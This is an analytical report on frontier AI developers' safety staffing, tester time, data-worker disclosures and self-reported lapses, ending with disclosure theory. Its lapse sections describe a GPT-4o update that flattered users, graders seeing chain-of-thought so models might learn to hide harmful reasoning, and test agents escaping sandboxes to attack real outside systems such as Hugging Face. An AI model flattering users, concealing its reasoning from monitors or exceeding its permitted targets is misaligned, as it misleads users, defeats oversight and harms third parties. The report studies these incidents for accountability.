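For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff of any team that works mainly on technical safety research. It asked them to count each person only once, even if that person splits their time between teams.

| Company | What it said about its safety teams | Technical staff |
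|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The heads of Safety Systems and Alignment, and eight "subteams and projects" | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No number |
| Z.ai | A Safety Center that works on immediate product safety | "10+" |
| Google DeepMind | No answer visible | No number |
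| xAI | Did not take part | No number |

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer with an overall grade of D-, gave a headcount, and its "10+" could mean 11 people or 90. The larger American companies gave only the names of teams or projects. These names show which subjects a company works on, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But OpenAI listed subteams and projects together, so a reader can't tell whether "Faithfulness & anti-scheming" is a department or a two-person project lasting a few months.

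The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Outsiders could miss such a team at a company that doesn't answer surveys, though xAI could easily correct the impression by publishing how many people work on safety.

Even a precise count of safety researchers would need to be compared with the company's total headcount. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it had employed 100 safety researchers on both dates, their share of the staff would have fallen from about 11% to 2%.

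Spending figures have the same weakness. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to a $25 billion commitment by its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, for health research and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to follow within twelve months. The resilience money supports independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but the commitment doesn't show what OpenAI spends on its own safety teams. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but these totals cover the whole company. An outsider would want both figures for safety work alone, because a safety team with plenty of researchers may still lack the computing power to finish its tests.

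### How long the testers had

The Future of Life Institute also asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to a model before its release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", but the layout of the published table does not show which two. The next option was "more than three weeks", so the longest access they gave apparently lasted three weeks at most. In their guide to the EU rules, Kodama and Chen note a recommended minimum of twenty business days, or four weeks.

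Evaluators may also be unable to use all of that time, because those who reach a query limit may have to wait before sending more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set such limits for evaluators, though they were higher than the limits for ordinary customers.

The survey's question about time covered only outside evaluators, so the answers don't show how much time a company's own safety staff have for testing. For the engineer whose colleagues ran only half of a test, the staff's time matters most.

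The timing of safety tests also affects testers. One company said that outside safety tests finished only after many of its teams were already using the model. This was probably OpenAI, since the Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. Another company said that its outside tests came first. If testers find a problem when hundreds of colleagues already rely on the model, they have to ask those colleagues to give it up, which is probably harder than asking them to wait for it.

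Developers that report a count of testing days would also need to specify which version people tested. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations and did not mention them in the model's summary card. Small changes may well be harmless, but outsiders who read the card would have assumed that the results described the exact model they were using.

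A short testing period plausibly leads to missed dangers, because testers try fewer ways of drawing out a harmful ability. The survey answers can't confirm this. Researchers would need to compare what testers found in two weeks with what those testers or users found later.

### Hours, on-call duty and turnover

The survey answers mention working hours only where companies describe emergencies. OpenAI mentioned "on-call rotations across functions" for responding to incidents. Z.ai ticked a box for a formal emergency plan with a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and another for at least one live drill in the previous year. Some staff at both companies must therefore be available at night, but neither company said how often staff are on call or whether it limits their on-call hours.

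Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. The press reports resignations over safety individually, but outsiders cannot tell whether five departures are alarming or ordinary without knowing the total number of leavers and the size of the team.

Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. At least 4,360 people, or 82% of the September 2026 staff, had therefore worked there for less than 21 months. The share is higher if any of the original 940 had left.

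New staff may notice faults that long-serving staff have stopped seeing, but they are less likely to know why a test exists, what went wrong the last time someone shortened it, or which executive will listen to an objection. Kroll and colleagues' account of the late shift at Chernobyl shows that unfamiliarity mattered in the control room. It is reasonable to ask whether fast hiring has weakened safety work at an AI developer, but the question can't be answered from the headcount.

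### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Anthropic has published the fullest account of daily work at a frontier developer. In August 2025, the company studied how AI was changing its staff's work. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length, and analysed how staff used Claude Code, its programming tool (Anthropic, 2025).

Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from an estimated 28% a year earlier, and got about 50% more done as a result, up from an estimated 20%. They thought that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including small tools, extra documentation and exploratory experiments. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, because they still had to check what Claude produced.

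These are estimates from memory, and the answer options for most questions were bands of twenty percentage points. Anthropic acknowledges an outside study by METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Anthropic also has a more objective measure that is consistent with its staff's estimates. Code changes merged per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

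Anthropic's survey does not show whether employees worked shorter days. Respondents generally reported spending somewhat less time on each kind of task and producing much more. Some spent much longer on tasks, often because they had to repair or understand code they had not written. Anthropic could not tell where the saved time went, but said it might have gone to more engineering work, checking Claude's output or activities outside work.

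The interviews are more directly relevant to safety. Some engineers worried about losing the skills they need to write and criticise code. Checking Claude's work takes the expertise that people lose when Claude does the work. One security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. This is one reported case of expert review catching a fault, and it doesn't indicate how many faults less experienced reviewers let through.

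Colleagues also talked to each other less. Many now took their questions to Claude first, and one person said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." A junior employee can use an informal question to mention that a test looks incomplete without making a formal complaint. If those conversations become rarer, some doubts may never reach a senior colleague, although the study did not examine this.

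Anthropic's published questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions, none of them about working hours, exhaustion, pressure to release a model or freedom to object. The question closest to wellbeing is about how much of the work done with Claude people would not have enjoyed doing themselves, and the average answer was 44%. The survey also collects respondents' names and teams. This does little harm in a study of programming habits, especially one that led to follow-up interviews, but it would be a poor way to find out whether people are afraid of their manager. The EU Code's example of a good culture survey is anonymous.

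The sample also has limits. Anthropic recruited people through internal channels and direct outreach, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part, and its staff has changed greatly since then. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Still, Anthropic published participants' worries even though they reflect poorly on its product. It also published the study's questions, so another developer could repeat the study and add the missing questions about workload.

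### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. False statements in it are riskier for the company than false statements in a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The buyers need not prove that the company intended to deceive them, though wilful falsehood can also be a crime. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

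This makes the headcount in the filing more reliable than a survey answer, but the filing can still be incomplete on working conditions. The SEC's 2020 rule on "human capital" required companies to report how many people they employ but let them judge which other measures, such as turnover, were material. A company could therefore leave out a team's exhaustion if it seemed unimportant to shareholders, even if it mattered greatly to safety.

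The same liability helps explain why the filing's risk section is so long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. In that section, Anthropic tells investors that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists even "within our organization". This acknowledgment doesn't indicate how many employees are worried or whether any of them have tried to stop a release.

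Anthropic also gave investors a more specific warning about using its models to do its own work, according to Nolan. It said they write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved during this work could undermine the research or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. The engineers in the 2025 study had worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude, and a year later the company presented a related danger as a business risk. A risk factor describes what could happen, so this disclosure doesn't show that supervision has failed.

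Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, uses the filing to report an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month. This is $1.7 billion divided by three months and by the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. Because the company was hiring quickly, the average number of employees during the quarter was probably lower and the true average cost higher. The average also doesn't show the difference in pay between a researcher with a large share award and an office manager.

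Much of this money comes as shares. Personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were almost six times those of a year earlier, and EconoTimes reports that $1.9 billion of the increase was stock-based compensation and $510 million was cash. Employees with shares gain when the company does well, and may lose if a delayed model lets a competitor get ahead. The EU Code lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among its signs of a healthy culture, and large share awards could encourage such risk-taking. They could equally make staff more careful, since a disaster would damage the share price. The published totals don't show which effect is stronger, or whether safety staff receive a different kind of pay.

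Revenue per employee is a poor guide to workload. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's figure at $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier and close to the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million. The nearly fivefold rise mostly reflects what customers pay for models that run on rented computers, and it would be the same whether engineers worked 40 hours a week or 80.

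The pressure to release is easier to see in the business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026), concludes that the core of the plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic tries to sound like a normal business in the filing by playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's interpretation, but an employee who wants to delay a model for two weeks of testing now works for a company that has told investors that falling behind is a threat.

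Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives employees one formal power. It provides for a special class of shares for staff other than the co-founders, with no financial rights and a vote only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz reads this as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Staff could therefore help to protect or weaken the trust's role. Because they hold the vote as a group, it is of little use to an individual engineer with a concern about a particular test.

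### What companies publish about data workers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects on society. In the first edition, in 2023, every company was opaque about data labour. Companies disclosed more in the second, in 2024, but much of the new information was clarification that they did not use human labour to create training data. Such statements earn credit for transparency but add no information about the conditions of workers elsewhere.

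The 2025 edition no longer has a separate group of indicators for data labour. Wan and colleagues moved the subject into a group of twelve indicators on how companies acquire data, which also covers public, licensed and machine-generated data. Companies can earn points in this group for disclosing, for example, the instructions they give to data workers. An outsider could then check whether those instructions cover what raters should do with a dangerous answer they don't understand.

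The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. xAI, new to the index, scored 14. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the decline in disclosure, because the indicators and the list of companies both changed. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish. These totals do not measure how companies treat workers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, which shows that a company can disclose far more than frontier developers do. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tended to score better.

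Anthropic states in its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, that suppliers must comply with its Vendor Code of Conduct, which includes labour and human rights requirements, and must apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. This general commitment could protect data workers employed by subcontractors of Anthropic's suppliers, if someone enforces it.

The statement appears under the heading of supply chain security. Vendors that store or process Anthropic's data must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. The same passage mentions no audit or certificate for labour standards. It also gives no hourly rate, minimum time per task, notice period or limit on exposure to disturbing material, so a data worker could not use it to tell whether a particular contract falls short.

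Giving raters too little time per task can make a model less safe. Suppose raters label 10,000 model answers, 200 of them dangerous, and miss one in ten of the dangerous ones because the time limit is too short. The developer receives 20 dangerous answers marked as safe, and may use them to train the filter meant to block such answers. A second, independent rater would reduce the 20 to about two, but would help much less if both raters hurry past the same long, technical answers. A developer could replace these invented numbers with real ones by publishing how often its raters disagree and how that changes when they have more time.

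Insecure contracts may discourage raters from reporting that their instructions treat a dangerous kind of answer as acceptable, especially if the developer, like OpenAI, usually asks contractors to go to their own employer first. Repeated exposure to violent or sexual material may also make raters less attentive, though the harm to raters would be reason enough to limit it. Both conditions could plausibly affect model safety, but a general code of conduct does not include the information needed to measure the effect.

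## What do developers disclose about their own lapses?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own lapses, which can reveal more about internal practice than a list of possible risks or a statement of values. These accounts contain dates, decisions and the names of tests, which staff, users or journalists can contradict. They may also show how the company behaved when safety conflicted with a launch. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct. The institute includes incident reporting among its indicators.

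A good account of a lapse covers what happened, who knew, which check failed and what changed. Suppose the company whose team ran only half of a safety test later writes, "We identified an issue in our evaluation process and have addressed it." Readers would learn almost nothing from that statement. A useful version would say that the team cut the test short because the launch was two days away, that an engineer told a manager, that the release checklist had no item for confirming the test was complete, and that it now has one. The account can identify people by role instead of name. Many engineering teams write "blameless" post-mortems, in which they look for faults in the process rather than someone to punish, so that people have less reason to hide what they did.

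The gap between the lapse and its disclosure also matters, as does who noticed first.

| Lapse | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users | 24–25 April 2025 | Within a week, with a fuller account on 2 May | Some testers had doubts, then users complained |
| Anthropic ran some evaluations late or incompletely | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | Anthropic |
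| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractor platforms | May 2025 to April 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI graded some models' reasoning by accident | Before several releases, the earliest in November 2025 | 7 May 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during security tests | From January 2026 | 30 July and September 2026 | Anthropic |

### The update that flattered users

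In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to training that had focused too much on short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. It did not mention any doubts inside the company. The longer account that followed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. With only the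 testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, OpenAI launched it, and afterwards described this as "the wrong call".

The human check had therefore worked, at least in part, but the developer gave the testers' impressions too little weight. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception were mainly used to track progress, and testers with a vague but correct worry had no rule they could cite to support it.

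OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only an impression and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even small updates. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they would have trouble checking the promise to block launches because they seldom hear about releases that a company holds back.

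Nobody independent checked the account when it appeared, but reporters later covered the same events. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*. Their version confirms the outline and is harsher on several details:

- OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss exactly that problem.
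- OpenAI attributed the launch to positive signals from users. Four employees said that users of this version were also more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.
- OpenAI said it had gone back to a version with "more balanced responses". Altman had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and these included the version the company restored.

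The first of these accounts may be consistent with OpenAI's, since a team can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it in a formal review. If that happened, OpenAI's report left out the useful finding that the warning was more specific than the record that reached the decision-makers.

OpenAI published quickly, but its users had already found the fault, so it could hardly have hidden the withdrawal. Its disclosure of the testers' doubts is better evidence of openness, because no outsider knew about them and they made the decision look worse.

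### Anthropic's shortfalls against its own framework

Anthropic first admitted falling short of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, after a year under the policy. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) cites a set of evaluations that finished three days late and confusion about where to record changes to placeholder tests. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces a fuller list. It includes some evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Evaluations in one domain were also not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

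The three-day delay is probably the least important of these lapses, though it is the easiest to remember. A test that gives a model only one attempt, without reasoning, can understate what the model can do, and the company may then decide that it needs fewer safeguards. The admission has some value because the public could not otherwise have known how Anthropic ran its internal tests. But it describes small faults that the company could admit with little harm to itself.

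The August 2026 risk report disclosed a much more serious lapse. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Any of them might have noticed a model answering a question it should have refused, but only if they knew a filter was supposed to be there.

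A summary of the report, posted on the trading platform Webull, says that Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The gap also undermined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which appeared while the filters were off and relied on an assessment by people who did not know this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the later document, notes that the company retroactively raised its earlier rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons, though the new rating is still no higher than "low".

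METR, an outside reviewer, examined only the section of Anthropic's February report on models that automate AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text (METR, 2026). METR therefore had no particular reason to look at filters on contractor platforms. Anthropic says in its framework that it aims to have credible outside parties review its risk reports, and this case shows why it matters which sections they cover.

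Outsiders also look for breaches themselves. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, which Smith summarises, argued that Anthropic had probably broken its policy by giving partners access to Claude Mythos Preview without publishing a required discussion of how the model affected its risk analysis. The relevant sentence of the policy covers models that Anthropic "publicly" deploys, so it may not apply to a release limited to partners. Outsiders could raise the question because they could compare a published rule with a published document, but they had no such way to find the missing filters.

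### Reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. During training, other models grade the answers. If these graders can also see the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, making the chain of thought less useful as a warning.

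On 7 May 2026 OpenAI reported that, during training, graders had seen the reasoning of several models it had since released. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a post about the announcement, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several versions of the Instant and mini models. The earliest is GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, so the oldest lapse was at least about six months old. OpenAI found the error after building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training. The error had passed through several releases, which suggests that the company had been relying on people to remember to keep reasoning from graders.

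OpenAI had much more choice about disclosing this lapse than about disclosing the flattering update, because nobody outside the company could have seen it happen. OpenAI also showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, before publication. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), Redwood's reviewer reports that OpenAI changed the text to address the most important criticisms and answered questions the draft had left open.

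The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading probably did little damage. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing these models. The remaining worry is about rare effects. If a model mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand affected exchanges and the grader marked it down each time, average scores would barely move, but over a very long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning it. Whether this is plausible depends partly on how much training OpenAI did, which the company treats as a commercial secret.

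Redwood Research also said that how convincing the report is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The report looks very reasonable to readers who assume the missing information supports OpenAI, and somewhat weaker to those who ignore every claim without published evidence. Readers who suspect OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence would find it "absolutely not convincing". The outside review improved the report considerably, but the reviewer worked from what OpenAI chose to share and did not inspect the training records.

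Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake, letting graders see the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. The error is probably easy to make, since two companies made it. Redwood's reviewer was more concerned about the organisations than about these models, and argued that companies must learn to prevent such errors before they affect several releases in a row.

### Anthropic's security tests

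On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. On 23 July Anthropic began checking its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually precise timeline. The company stopped all such tests on 23 July, found three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed anything.

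The models were supposed to work in a sealed environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught this by checking the connections before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. The instructions to the models also did not specify which systems they could target. The nuclear and oil industries had already learned to manage this kind of gap in responsibility between a company and its contractor.

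Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In July, the company searched about 141,000 test runs. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The fourth incident became public about eight months after it happened, and disclosure might have taken longer if Anthropic had not had to prepare its records for an outsider.

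Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It now attributed their behaviour partly to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

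In July, Anthropic had also listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same record, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance. Both corrections made the company look worse than its first account had. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly had limited the July analysis. Publishing early and correcting later is still more useful to outsiders than waiting months for a polished account, provided the correction is as prominent as the first claim.

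Anthropic had begun changing its procedures by 31 August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared. It has since set security requirements for test partners and added more monitoring. It also disclosed an unfavorable result from testing the new monitors on the old incidents. One type would have missed the most serious of the three from July.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR may look at records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

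### What METR could and could not investigate at OpenAI

METR had already investigated the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search. In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July, about a week after the attack, led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

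OpenAI and METR each published a report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records when they pointed out gaps. They read the agents' reasoning and messages and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas many press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers.

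The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits for its experiments. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and it stated that OpenAI had not. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

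In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that the investigators had used AI, including the model responsible for some of the bad behaviour, to analyse the records. METR itself describes its AI assistants as often unreliable, but three people could not have read more than a thousand very long records in six days.

The scope of METR's investigation is a greater limitation for anyone interested in safety culture. METR studied what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents during training, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on OpenAI for answers to organisational questions, such as which warnings staff missed. The company admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini notes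 that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself.

### The reporting paradox

Outsiders see only the lapses that a developer notices and decides to publish. Suppose one developer has 10 serious lapses in a year, notices 8 and publishes 6. Another has 40, notices 5 and publishes 1. The second would look safer to anyone counting published reports, although it had four times as many lapses and missed most of them. Counts of internal reports by staff have the same problem.

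In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz counts Anthropic's 186-page August risk report as a moderately positive sign, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it describes and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He adds the condition that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check using the report itself.

A count of incidents is more informative when the company also publishes how many records it examined. Anthropic's July report traced the three incidents to six runs out of 141,006, so readers could see both the rate and the size of the search. A company that reports no incidents without saying how many records it examined may not have examined any. Setting rules in advance for what to disclose would also help, because it would be harder for companies to publish minor lapses and withhold embarrassing ones. Anthropic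 says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

Disclosing a lapse does not excuse it. Operating for eleven months without a required filter is a serious failure, and a company that keeps reporting the same kind of mistake isn't learning from its reports. But if customers and journalists treat every admission as proof that a company is worse than competitors that disclose nothing, the easiest response is to look less hard for lapses.

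All of these self-reports come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that isn't evidence that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has had fewer lapses. California could compare the developers better, using the confidential incident reports it receives from them.

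## When is a disclosure evidence of safe practice, and when is it reputation management?

A disclosure is evidence that a developer works safely only if careful companies are more likely to publish it than careless ones. If both would publish the same text, it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart, even if every word is true. Economists and sociologists have competing theories about why organisations disclose information. Some imply that a company that says a lot about safety is probably good at it, and others that it may be compensating for a poor record.

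### When a false statement costs more

Signalling theory comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't tell how productive applicants will be but can see their education. Education distinguishes the more productive applicants only if they can get it at a lower cost, counting time and effort as well as money.

In Spence's example, weaker workers are worth 1 to the employer and stronger workers 2. A unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who studied that long would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A stronger worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and therefore studies. The employer can now tell the groups apart, although the education made nobody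 more productive. If the employer required only half a unit, weaker workers would study too, and the employer could no longer use education to tell the groups apart.

A disclosure is more informative if it is harder for a careless company to make than for a careful one. A long safety framework may take lawyers and researchers months to write, but it may take a careless company no longer than a careful one. A promise to publish every missed safety test is more informative, because keeping it would do little harm to a company that rarely misses one and a great deal to a company that misses one every month.

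Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers publish several safety documents a year, so a false statement in one can also make people distrust later ones, but only if someone discovers that it is false.

### When silence is bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide facts but can't misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this the "unraveling" argument.

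Suppose four developers have surveyed their staff anonymously, and the shares who feel free to raise concerns are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Outsiders know that each developer has a result but not what it is. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average of 60% for every developer, so the two at 90% and 70% gain by publishing. Outsiders then assume an average of 40% for the two that remain silent, so the one at 50% publishes as well. Outsiders can then infer that the last developer has the worst result.

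This works only under demanding conditions, which AI developers often don't meet:

- Outsiders must know that the company has the information, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2025). A developer that never surveyed its staff looks the same from outside as one that is hiding a terrible result.
- Disclosure must cost the company nothing, as the slides also specify. In practice, detailed test results could help a competitor or someone who is suing the company.
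- The company must know what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) treats uncertainty about this as a reason for silence. A developer with 200 staff reports in a year can't be sure whether readers will see a healthy speak-up culture or a company in trouble.
- Readers must be able to take in all the facts. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of them, and the salesman picks the most favourable. Many people will read a launch announcement but not a 186-page risk report, so the company largely chooses which facts they see.
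- Readers must be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the other side were too trusting about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback.

None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index publishes statistics on the outcomes of its internal reports. If the unraveling argument held, the company with the best figures would have published them by now. Perhaps none has good figures, but some may never have compiled any, and others may expect readers to misunderstand a high number. Outsiders also can't use silence to rank the companies when all of them are silent. A company's silence is more informative when its competitors have disclosed what it hasn't,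 as with whistleblowing policies now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs.

### Policies written for outside audiences

According to legitimacy theory, companies disclose information under public pressure, to protect the social acceptance they need to keep operating. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016), a review of the research, explains that companies with poor records may be under the most pressure and so disclose the most. It cites a study which found that other oil companies disclosed significantly more about the environment after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, although the spill had not made their own operations any cleaner. OpenAI's first public whistleblowing policy also followed a scandal, the dispute over its exit agreements. That timing fits legitimacy theory, but it doesn't mean the policy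 is bad.

Decoupling means keeping formal policies for outside audiences while daily work follows other rules. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. When the official rules get in the way, managers often leave them in place, let staff solve problems informally and avoid inspections that might expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

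Meyer and Rowan expected this most in organisations whose output is hard for outsiders to judge, which they said included research and development units. Safety work at an AI developer fits this description because few outsiders can judge whether a model is safe, even when they can read that the company has a safety committee. Meyer and Rowan also observed that organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ greatly in practice. If so, the accountability provisions that METR found in all twelve safety frameworks are weak evidence of how any one company operates.

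The theories therefore lead to different conclusions about a developer that publishes a lot. Under signalling theory, its practice is probably good if making the same statements would hurt a careless company. Under legitimacy theory, its practice may be worse than average. If decoupling is common, the documents are a poor guide to its practice. Neither legitimacy theory nor decoupling requires anyone to lie, because a company can truthfully describe a committee without mentioning that nobody listens to it.

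### What companies disclosed about pollution

Researchers can test these predictions on pollution by comparing a company's disclosures with separate data, such as figures on toxic releases. In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2008), Clarkson, Li and colleagues found that cleaner companies voluntarily disclosed more, as signalling theory predicts. But they also found patterns that only theories of social and political pressure could explain. Cho and colleagues identified 27 studies of the question, and the table shows six with conflicting results.

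| Study | Companies | Which companies disclosed more |
|---|---|---|
| Ingram and Frazier (1980) | 40 | No significant difference |
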